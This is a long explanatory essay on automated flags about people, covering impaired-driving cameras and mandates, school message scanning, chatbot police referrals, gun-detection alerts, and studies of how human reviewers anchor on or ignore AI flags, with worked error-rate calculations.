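In September 2025, Collins told Dow that the impairment system was "still in the oven". The commissioner's January 2026 report describes the previous year's action against drink- and drug-driving, including training 60 more officers to use roadside drug wipes, but doesn't mention the camera. Acusensus's older system, which does the easier task of spotting phones and unworn seat belts, detected about 5,500 offenses in Devon and Cornwall between July and November 2024.

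### The American mandate

The 2021 US law doesn't require a human to receive the flag. According to NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress, new cars must have technology that monitors the driver's performance, checks whether the driver's BAC is at or above 0.08 percent, or both. The technology must also be able to "prevent or limit" driving. It must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without any action by the driver, such as blowing into a tube. The final rule was due in November 2024, though the law allows an extension of up to three years.

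In February 2026, NHTSA gave several other reasons for not having a rule besides its estimate of errors across 227 billion trips. Its two reviews of the technology in 2024 found no product on sale that detected alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Most driver-monitoring cameras already in cars are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness. Some state governments have test vehicles with alcohol sensors, but the driver has to blow toward the sensor.

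Testing is another obstacle. A federal safety standard must be objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether a car will pass. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person breathing out. Imitating a drunk person's gaze and steering is much harder, and NHTSA says camera systems would need additional test tools. This favors breath sensors, although cameras may be cheaper because many cars already have them.

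NHTSA also hasn't decided how accurate the technology must be. Without a target, nobody can determine whether a device is ready, and a dashboard warning would need a different target from a lock-out.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the campaign group that backed the law, says the technology already exists. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. MADD also points out that carmakers received a design for a breath sensor in 2025, and that the supplier Smart Eye expects its alcohol-detecting camera system to be in two Japanese models in 2028. S&P Global's *Seeing Machines adds alcohol impairment detection to driver monitoring system* (2025) reports that Seeing Machines, a supplier whose monitoring system is in more than 3.7 million cars, announced that year that it could detect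 alcohol impairment to the level European safety ratings require.

These announcements show that companies expect to sell such systems, but they don't include the error rates NHTSA is asking for. NHTSA's caution about lock-outs at the legal limit seems justified, because the camera did poorly at that level in the simulator study by Eichelberger and colleagues. The estimate of 10,000 lives assumes that the technology stops every trip by a drunk driver, which none of these products is known to do.

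MADD has the better case on cost. It estimates that the breath system would cost $150 to $200 per car at first, and that a software upgrade for existing cameras would cost under $10. Fitting a $200 device to about 16 million new cars a year would cost $3.2 billion, while NHTSA puts the social cost of deaths in alcohol-related crashes at $165 billion a year. Preventing even a tenth of those deaths would justify the cost of the hardware, leaving aside the harm from false alarms.

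### The fight in Congress

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Andy Harris, chair of the conservative Republican House Freedom Caucus, described it as the federal government controlling people's cars, according to the Office of Rep. Cloud's *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. The law's definition doesn't support that description, because it has the car detect impairment and includes no remote control by officials. MADD adds that the law doesn't authorize anyone to collect or share driver data. That doesn't mean the law forbids it, so the privacy objection has some force.

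CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* reports that opponents also raise due process, which seems to be their best argument. A sober driver can explain herself to a suspicious officer or ask for a breath test, but she may have nobody to appeal to if her car locks her out at midnight. Designers could address much of this objection by adding a quick second test that lets the driver clear herself.

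In January 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against cutting off funds for the mandate. Fifty-seven Republicans voted with the majority, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*. The agenda for one House subcommittee hearing that month included both the DRIVE to HALT Drunk Driving Act and a repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Examining Legislative Options to Strengthen Motor Vehicle Safety* (2026).

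Opponents did better in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a transport funding bill that would block money for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). MADD's chief executive, Stacey Stewart, said the amendment would replace a safety requirement with the possibility of a study. In July, Representative Scott Perry was still pressing for full repeal, citing privacy and cost. McGreevy's *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* (2026) covers his bill.

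*KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule as of late October. Carmakers therefore have no standard to meet, and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects the widespread claim that the devices will arrive in 2027. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, Davis (2026) expects Congress to take up a long-term transportation bill next year, which may give it another chance to change the mandate.

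Safety ratings may put the technology in cars sooner than the law does. MADD says Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, planned to start awarding points for impairment detection in mid-2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety will add features that address impaired driving to the criteria for its top award by 2030. A carmaker that wants a high rating but fears angering customers has a reason to choose a mild response to detected impairment, such as a warning.

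### Europe's warnings for drowsy and distracted drivers

The European Union already requires new cars to warn drivers who seem drowsy or distracted. The European Commission adopted the drowsiness rule in 2021, and it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Its reference standard is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 to 9. The car must warn the driver at level 8, when staying awake takes some effort.

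To pass, a system needs an average sensitivity above 40 percent in the manufacturer's tests with human drivers, so a system that misses more than half of the drowsy episodes can be legal. The threshold is low, but a missed warning leaves the driver no worse off than in an older car, unless the driver has come to rely on the system. Sensitivity alone is not enough to judge a system, because a system can raise it by warning people more often.

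The distraction rule has covered all new cars since July 2026. A car must warn a driver who looks down, for instance at a phone in their lap, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for six seconds at lower speeds down to 20 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 49 meters in 3.5 seconds. The camera can observe where the driver is looking, so a tester can check the threshold with a stopwatch and doesn't have to establish whether the driver was thinking about the road.

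### When the driver can't take over

Both European warnings go to the driver. That works for distraction, because looking up solves the problem, and a drowsy driver can at least pull over for a rest. A drunk driver can't become sober by responding to a warning, and alcohol may also impair the judgment needed to heed it.

The problem is worse in a partly automated car, which can't safely return the steering to a driver it has flagged as drunk. It has to warn the driver, limit what the car can do, stop safely or call someone else.

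Volvo said in 2019 that if a driver showed signs of intoxication or distraction and didn't respond to warnings, its future cars might limit their speed, alert the company's assistance service, and finally slow down and park. This order makes sense because the earlier steps do less harm if the flag is wrong. However, even limiting a car's speed can be dangerous on a highway where other traffic is fast.

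If the car stops in a traffic lane, another car could hit it from behind, or the driver might get out and walk into traffic. The car therefore has to compare two dangerous options. Suppose that handing back control leads to a crash once in 100,000 times with a sober driver and 20 times in 100,000 with a drunk one, and that stopping in the lane leads to one 5 times in 100,000. If p is the probability that the driver is drunk, stopping is safer when:

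20p + 1(1 − p) > 5

This gives p > 4/19, or about 21 percent. If the car can reach a hard shoulder where stopping causes only 2 crashes in 100,000, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. These rates are invented, and the calculation treats all crashes as equally bad. Still, the example shows that the same flag can justify stopping on one stretch of road and not on another, so the car needs data on where it can stop as well as on who is driving.

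Calling a human operator would help most when the cause is unclear. The operator could ask questions and send an ambulance if the driver seemed to be having a stroke. But the operator couldn't smell alcohol or examine the driver, and slurred speech could be a sign of either drunkenness or a stroke. Staffing would also be difficult, because a 99.9 percent accurate device would produce roughly 227 million false flags a year. If every flag went to an operator, that would mean more than 600,000 needless calls a day.

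Detecting alcohol before the car moves avoids most of these difficulties. Keeping a parked car from starting doesn't endanger traffic, and the driver can call a taxi or ask a sober passenger to drive. A breath sensor might work before the trip, but a system that relies on steering has nothing to measure until the car is moving. Carmakers who use cameras and driving data because the hardware is already in the car may therefore get a flag only after the trip has begun, when it is harder to act on safely.

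### Software that reads students' messages

In schools, a person receives the flag, but the software's task is harder because it has to infer what a student means. Gaggle, a widely used American product, scans what students write in their school accounts for signs of violence, bullying or self-harm. According to a 2025 investigation by the Associated Press and the Seattle Times, the software sends a possible problem to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it may be serious. The reviewers phone the school if the danger seems imminent, and may ask police for a welfare check if nobody answers.

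The Associated Press obtained records of about 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had flagged over ten months for the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. In one case, Gaggle wrongly flagged photography students' work as nudity. The district later changed its settings to reduce false alarms.

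The predictive value was a little over one-third, according to the officials' judgment. If the company's reviewers checked these alerts as described, that figure already reflects one round of human screening. It could still be quite good for something as rare as a student planning suicide, if the only consequence of an alert is a tactful conversation. The records don't show how many students in danger the software missed. The officials' judgment is also a weak reference standard, because officials may dismiss a real warning or take a bad joke seriously.

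A flag can lead to far more severe consequences than a conversation. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing people after classmates teased her about her tan. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother told the Associated Press that police strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment, not a police matter.

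Patterson's defense is reasonable for the software's intended use. But a Tennessee law from that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a rule leaves school staff very little room to judge a flag, so a threshold chosen to prompt a conversation can lead to an arrest. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalizations may have saved a child's life, but the count doesn't separate them from the mistakes.

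Cameras that detect weapons have a similar problem. In Baltimore County, police handcuffed a student because of a false gun alert. Schools usually have more time to review written messages, and a counselor who reads the rest of the conversation can often tell that a threat was a joke or that an alarming paragraph came from an English essay.

### When a chatbot company calls the police

Chatbot companies have to make these judgments about far more people. In August 2025, OpenAI published its procedure for ChatGPT users who seem to be planning to harm others. Its systems send their conversations to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI said at the time that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The following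 month, it began alerting parents when a teenager with a linked account seems to be in acute distress.

The number of users helps explain why a company would set a high threshold. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector with sensitivity and specificity of 99.9 percent would flag nearly all of these people and about 800,000 others every week. No small team could read two million people's conversations, so a company must use automatic responses, such as showing a crisis line, for nearly everyone.

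A company that sets a high threshold for alerting police can miss a dangerous user. In June 2025, OpenAI identified and banned an account whose user had described gun violence. Employees discussed telling the Canadian police, according to the Wall Street Journal, but the company concluded that there wasn't a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since changed its criteria and said that it would now refer the account it banned to police. It also found that the user had opened a second account after the ban.

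The software flagged the case and people read the flag, but the case did not meet the second threshold, for referral to the police. Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense for an emergency call, but it excludes someone who is months away from acting. A company could set a lower threshold for asking a specialist to assess the person and keep the higher one for sending officers.

One terrible case isn't enough to establish that the old threshold was wrong, just as four charges aren't enough to show that a camera works. Suppose that one in 1,000 similar accounts belongs to someone who will kill eight people. At NHTSA's figure of $14.1 million per death, referring all 1,000 to the police would be worthwhile if the police always prevented the attack and each needless referral did less than about $113,000 of harm. If the police prevented one attack in ten, that limit would be about $11,000.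 The company can count such accounts, but to choose a threshold it would also need to know what their owners go on to do, and it will rarely learn that about users it has banned.

### Published error figures

The table sets these systems side by side. For the US mandate, it describes what the law requires, since there is no rule yet.

| Setting | Behavior read | Inferred state | Receiver | Consequence | Known error figures |
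|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devon and Cornwall camera | Car's movement, driver's face and eyes | Impairment by drink or drugs | Police down the road | Possible stop and tests | None; four drivers charged |
| US mandate | Driver's performance, or BAC measured directly | Impairment, or BAC of 0.08 percent or more | None required | Car prevents or limits driving | None; no accuracy target yet |
| EU drowsiness warning | Steering or signs in the driver's face | Sleepiness of 8 or more out of 9 | Driver | Warning | Sensitivity must exceed 40 percent in tests |
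| EU distraction warning | Direction of gaze | Inattention | Driver | Warning | Time limits of 3.5 and 6 seconds, not error rates |
| Gaggle in schools | Messages and documents | Risk of violence or self-harm | Company reviewers, then school staff | Conversation, discipline or police | Almost two-thirds of about 1,200 alerts in Lawrence were nonissues |
| ChatGPT, harm to others | Conversations | Intent to harm someone | Company reviewers, then possibly police | Ban or police referral | None; one known case not referred before a mass killing |

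Only the Lawrence figure is a count of false flags from a system in everyday use, and the Associated Press got it through a public records request. Private companies generally don't have to answer such requests, but police forces do. Dawlish Today's breath-test figures came from a freedom of information request to Devon and Cornwall Police, and someone could file another to ask how many drivers officers stopped during the camera trial.

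## What people do when they receive a flag

A count of the cars that officers stopped in Devon would help show how many of the camera's flags were right, but not how a flag changes an officer's judgment at the car window. People who receive a flag may give it more weight than its accuracy warrants, or let it influence how they interpret later evidence, both of which count as *anchoring*. They may also learn to ignore flags.

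A receiver can take a flag seriously without anchoring on it. Suppose 1 percent of the people a system observes are drunk, and the system detects drunkenness with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is drunk by 90/5, or 18, from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a probability of about 15 percent. A receiver whose estimate rises from 1 to 15 percent has used the flag correctly, but one who becomes nearly certain has made a mistake, even if the person turns out to be drunk.

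Good evidence may not undo the mistake. Suppose the receiver then runs a check that 90 percent of people with the flagged condition fail and 5 percent of everyone else fails, and the flagged person passes. A receiver who started with a 15 percent estimate that the person had the condition should now lower it to about 2 percent and let the person go. A receiver who started at 95 percent and reasons correctly from there still ends at 67 percent. An anchored receiver may also misread the check, for example by scoring a small wobble as a failure.

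People can be overconfident without a flag, as the officers in the San Diego cannabis trial were. To measure a flag's effect, researchers therefore have to compare people who received one with people who didn't.

### Police officers and a false report of a gun

Taylor (2019), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, made that comparison with 306 working police officers in a firearms simulator. Each officer heard a recorded dispatch call about a possible trespasser, then faced a video of a man who matched the description and quickly pulled a phone out of his pocket. According to *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a summary from the University of Colorado Denver, 28 percent of the officers who heard only the basic call shot him. The share was 62 percent among officers who also heard an update that he "appeared to be holding a gun",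 and 6 percent among those whose update said that he appeared to be talking on a cellphone.

Taylor attributes the extra shootings to confirmation bias. The officers may also have been treating the dispatcher as a fairly reliable witness, which isn't foolish. The false gun message multiplied the odds of shooting by about four, and the true phone message divided them by about six, so the officers relied on the true message at least as much as on the false one. To tell whether they relied on the dispatcher too much, we would need to know how often such messages are right on the street.

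Under either explanation, the result matters for AI flags because a wrong message caused harm when it reached people who had very little time. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time. *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (Forepaugh, 2020) reports a preliminary analysis of another set of police simulations, in which the threat described in the dispatch message mattered more to officers' decisions than the suspect's race.

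### Experts with time to look

Time pressure can't explain similar results from forensic examiners, who normally work at a desk. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case some years before. They told the examiners that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the match. The sample was tiny, and the hint was very strong.

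Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, re-examined a DNA sample from a rape case. Analysts who knew about the case had concluded that they couldn't exclude a suspect. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four found the sample inconclusive. Some of the disagreement may come from different laboratory standards, but the original analysts' knowledge of the case is an obvious possible cause.

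Radiology has the most experiments with AI advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

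| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62 percent of the last 40 mammograms, and the very experienced ones on about 71 percent. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70 percent. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than the fake AI because they followed most of its mistakes and also rejected some of its correct answers.

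The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions that the readers were responding to a simulated system, not a product in use. A radiologist whose software was wrong three times in ten would presumably notice. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged without one.

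*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment that included that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without the marks, but only 23 percent with them. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60 to 47 percent. For very experienced readers, it was 63 percent both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so very experienced readers may be more susceptible to false marks than this result suggests.

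The absence of a flag can mislead people too. In July 2026, Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham published an eye-tracking study of radiologists reading a test set of 60 mammograms, which Hall (2026) describes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The AI missed the cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14. When it missed the cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent to 39 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancer cases less often and for less time.

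Looking less carefully at an unflagged image is partly reasonable. In a screening population where 0.4 percent of women have cancer, a clear result from a system with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity lowers the probability of cancer to about 0.04 percent. But the cases the AI misses are exactly the ones for which the hospital needs a human reader. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to cover the same work, concludes that thresholds should take this into account. A developer who raises the threshold to reduce false flags would therefore miss more cases than expected from the AI's miss rate alone, because people look less carefully when there is no flag.

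Flags can still do more good than harm on average. A study published a week after Taib's in the same journal found that AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists toward that of breast specialists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the feedback helps overall if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback and lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback, so for them the AI has to be right more than about 42 percent of the time.

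If an illness causes the system to wrongly flag a driver every week, that driver meets the people who receive the flags only when the AI has made those people's judgment worse.

### How much a human check removes

Companies and agencies often answer worries about false flags by pointing out that a human reviews every flag. How much this helps depends on how independently the human judges. If the system's false alarm rate is 5 percent and the reviewer confirms one false flag in ten, the combined false alarm rate is 0.5 percent. If the reviewer is swayed by the flag and confirms six in ten, the combined rate is 3 percent.

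The table applies this to 10,000 people, using the 1 percent base rate and the error rates from the start of the section. Both receivers confirm nine in ten correct flags.

| | In the state | Not in the state | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Confirmed by an independent receiver | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Confirmed by an anchored receiver | 81 | 297 | 21% |

The anchored receiver handles the same 585 flags at the same salary cost, but most of the flags they confirm are still false alarms. If others trust the result more because a person approved it, the organization may be worse off than with no check at all.

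People who receive a flag don't always defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a radiologist or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if it came from the AI rather than a radiologist. Yet final accuracy was lower when the AI went first, 80.8 percent against 85.0, because the researchers had set its threshold at a level that produced too many false alarms. Skeptical readers couldn't make up for these, and they also dismissed a few cancers the AI had found.

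Another option is for the human and the AI to judge separately. The same paper describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced the second of two radiologists as an independent reader. The hospital needed half as many initial human readings and found about as many cancers, but 38 percent more cases went to arbitration because the two readers disagreed. Independent judging creates this extra work because the judgments sometimes differ. If the human and the AI almost never disagree, either both are very good or one is copying the other.

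### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The school's cameras feed gun-detection software from the company Omnilert. The software flagged an object in Allen's hand, and Omnilert's reviewers passed the alert on, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which now represents the students.

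Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
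- 7:23: the first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

The students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. They allege that officers pointed guns at them, made them kneel, and handcuffed and searched them, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026).

So one human check worked within two minutes, and then another person undid it. According to the Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

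Fifteen people received the alert, though most were supposed to treat it only as information. If every recipient can call the police, sending an alert to more people makes it more likely that someone will report a false alarm. For example, if each of 15 recipients independently reported 1 percent of cancelled alerts by mistake, the police would receive reports of 14 percent of them.

The principal also had little reason to think that an alert meant a gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. Matthews says that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96 percent of the software's initial detections. Together, these figures suggest that fewer than one initial detection in 2,500 needed the police. The lawsuit, however, alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. These figures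 don't measure quite the same thing, because an alert about a replica can be correct without needing the police, but the difference is large. If the principal saw the 90 percent figure and didn't know how few alerts had needed the police, believing the alert was an understandable mistake.

The officers had even less information. In the official account, they were responding to a person with a weapon, with no mention of a camera, a probability or a cancellation. They were in much the same position as Taylor's second group, facing a young man who might have something in his hand.

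Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, has asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white. The inspector general concluded that the software showed no bias because it tracks objects and doesn't consider race, which leaves Davis's question about the principal unanswered.

The inspector general recommended more training, a review of how many people get alerts, and the use of Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The Lawyers' Committee wants cancellations to go into the police dispatch system automatically, dispatchers to confirm that an alert is still active, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. Sending cancellations automatically seems the most promising of these changes because it would work even if a worried principal forgot the training.

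### Flags that people ignore

Matthews also reports that a student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville high school alleges that Omnilert's software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. Lowering the detection threshold would reduce such misses but produce more of the false flags that people learn to ignore.

Hospitals call this *alarm fatigue*. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days, too many for nurses to respond to every one. Of the 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that they examined, 89 percent were false.

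People often respond to only some alarms when the alarms are unreliable. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task that alarms kept interrupting. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true, and most volunteers responded to roughly that share of them. If a receiver did the same with flags that are right 15 percent of the time, and couldn't tell good flags from bad, they would check only about 14 of the 90 people the system had correctly flagged, in effect reducing sensitivity from 90 percent to 14. With the costs used earlier, a brief check is worthwhile when a flag has more than about a 4 percent chance of being right, so the receiver should check everyone who is flagged.

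Rarity can also cause misses when people are trying their best. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. In a 2025 editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe applied the point to AI in breast screening. If AI removes half the mammograms, the share of the rest that show cancer rises only from about 0.4 to 0.8 percent, so radiologists will still hardly ever see it. A system that raises the share of cases containing the target to 15 percent should save the receiver time and also make the search itself easier.

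Anchoring and alarm fatigue can exist in the same organization. By late 2025, Baltimore County staff had received thousands of Omnilert alerts, nearly all without consequence. The safety staff who routinely handle these alerts dismissed the one from Kenwood in about two minutes. A principal, who isn't normally responsible for judging alerts, overreacted to it. Someone who sees a single flag has only the picture to judge by, without the chance to learn the base rate from the full stream of flags.

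### Taking back the steering wheel

When a partly automated car returns control to its driver, the danger is usually that the driver has no idea what is happening on the road, rather than a mistaken idea.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from the automated system at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the slowest driver would have traveled about 800 meters before taking over. People who were doing something else, such as reading, took longer.

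Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over from an automated system. A driver can have their hands on the wheel and look as if they have taken over long before they can judge whether the next lane is free.

Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, a car that signals the driver to take over generally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop on its own. In these experiments, that is enough time for many drivers to take hold of the wheel, but not all, and it is not enough for them to steer steadily. The volunteers were also fit to drive. Drivers who are given control because they seem drowsy or ill should be expected to do worse, and published takeover times for alert volunteers don't show how much worse. Designers should at least plan for the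 slowest drivers instead of the average.

### Judging first and seeing the evidence

One proposed remedy for anchoring is to have the receiver record an opinion before seeing the flag. This doesn't prevent anchoring by itself, since everyone in the X-ray study gave an opinion first and wrong AI feedback still made their final answers worse. But a supervisor can compare the first opinions with the final answers to find out whether people switch from wrong to right or from right to wrong after seeing a flag.

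People also can't judge first when the flag is the only reason they are looking. An officer down the road from the Devon camera would never have noticed most of the flagged cars. The police could still have one officer stop the car and a second score the roadside tests without knowing whether the stop began with a flag or a broken tail light. That would take two officers, and the first couldn't tell the second the reason for the stop, but it would keep the flag from influencing whether the second officer counts a small wobble as a clue.

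Another remedy is to show the evidence behind the flag as well as the result. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* describes a test with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30 percent of the AI's suggested grades by one category without telling the radiologists. When these altered grades appeared alone, the researchers counted automation bias in 36.1 percent of cases and anchoring, measured separately, in 33.9 percent. When a heatmap also showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, both rates fell to about 17 percent.

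AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that junior readers improved most, with automation bias falling from 41.7 to 20.0 percent, while senior readers still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. However, every reader completed the conditions in the same order, with the heatmaps last. By then they were seeing the mammograms for the third time and had already used the AI. Breaks of at least a month between sessions would have limited what they remembered, but practice could still explain part of the improvement.

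In Baltimore, the principal had the video and an enlarged picture and still called the police, so showing receivers the evidence may not be enough. Evidence helps receivers who know what a false alarm typically looks like, but others may find a picture of a blurry object in a hand more persuasive than a number.

### Stating the track record and writing down reasons

A receiver who knows how often similar flags have been right can avoid the first kind of anchoring. Doctors handle such information much better as counts than as percentages. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) asked 48 doctors to work out the probability of disease after a positive test. The doctors got 10 percent of the problems right with percentages and 46 percent with counts such as "8 out of every 1,000 women". A Baltimore alert could have included the line "fewer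 than 10 in 1,000 of these alerts have needed the police".

Even so, more than half of the doctors' answers to the easier version were wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each AI output. That would help only if the probabilities were well calibrated. Showing the 90 percent alleged in the Kenwood case would have made things worse.

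Dratsch also suggests making users feel accountable for their decisions. One way is to have them write down their reasons, as radiology trainees did in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* when they reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some trainees changed their grade because the AI's output had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. Those who kept their grade but changed how confident they were did so mainly because they trusted the AI. A system that records only final decisions would miss this second group. If a flag made an officer who was already inclined to arrest feel certain, the arrest figures wouldn't show it, but the officer might well skip the breath test.

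Written reasons are useful only if they come from the person who received the flag. An Arizona court faced this issue after a state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera on October 29, 2026. The trooper reported that Quidera had driven at about 100 mph on an interstate in Phoenix shortly after midnight, that his breath smelled of alcohol, that there were open containers in the car, and that he had shown all six clues on a roadside test. Those facts, if true, made a strong case for an arrest, but the report ended with a note that the trooper had produced it with help from Truleo, an AI program that drafts police reports.

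Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner who heard the case, ordered Quidera's release. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), he said that the court couldn't meaningfully weigh whether an AI had written the factual allegations, and so was "unable to determine probable cause at this time". This is narrower than finding no probable cause, and Fenzel said the case could still go forward. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Quidera then failed to appear in court on November 12.

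The note also said that everything in the report came from the officer's own account, and the department's lawyer told ABC News that troopers must check each draft against body camera footage before a supervisor reviews it. Fenzel's doubt is still reasonable. Software that has drafted many drunk-driving reports could easily add a phrase about bloodshot eyes. A tired trooper checking a fluent draft may approve the phrase, as anyone else receiving a machine's output might, and later remember seeing bloodshot eyes.

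As a side effect, the ruling gives officers a reason to hide their use of AI, because disclosing it now risks losing a suspect. Courts could avoid this by asking for the officer's own notes. If the officer writes down each clue during the tests, before any software drafts the report, a judge can compare the notes with the report and see what the software added.

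## How to test a flag before relying on it

A person needs to know how often similar flags are right to weigh a flag properly. The accuracy of flags in the roadside studies is disputed, largely because of which drivers the researchers tested. A company that builds an automated system can avoid this dispute by planning its tests differently.

Monash University's *World-first study tests distraction and fatigue in drivers* describes a good model, a system for trucks that uses cameras to watch the driver's eyes and head. When the system detects fatigue or distraction, it vibrates the seat and alerts a monitoring center, and the truck company can then contact the driver. Suppose a company builds a version that looks for drivers with a BAC of 0.08 percent or more and flags them to a remote operator.

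### Start from the action

The company has to decide how the operator will respond to a flag. Suppose the operator phones the driver, who pulls over at the next safe place and blows into a breath tester in the cab. In the earlier examples, a brief check did 1 unit of harm and missing a drunk driver did 50, so a call is worth making if the flag has more than about a 2 percent chance of being right. If one trip in 1,800 is impaired and the system catches 80 percent of those, it can wrongly flag up to 2.2 percent of sober trips and the calls will still be worth making.

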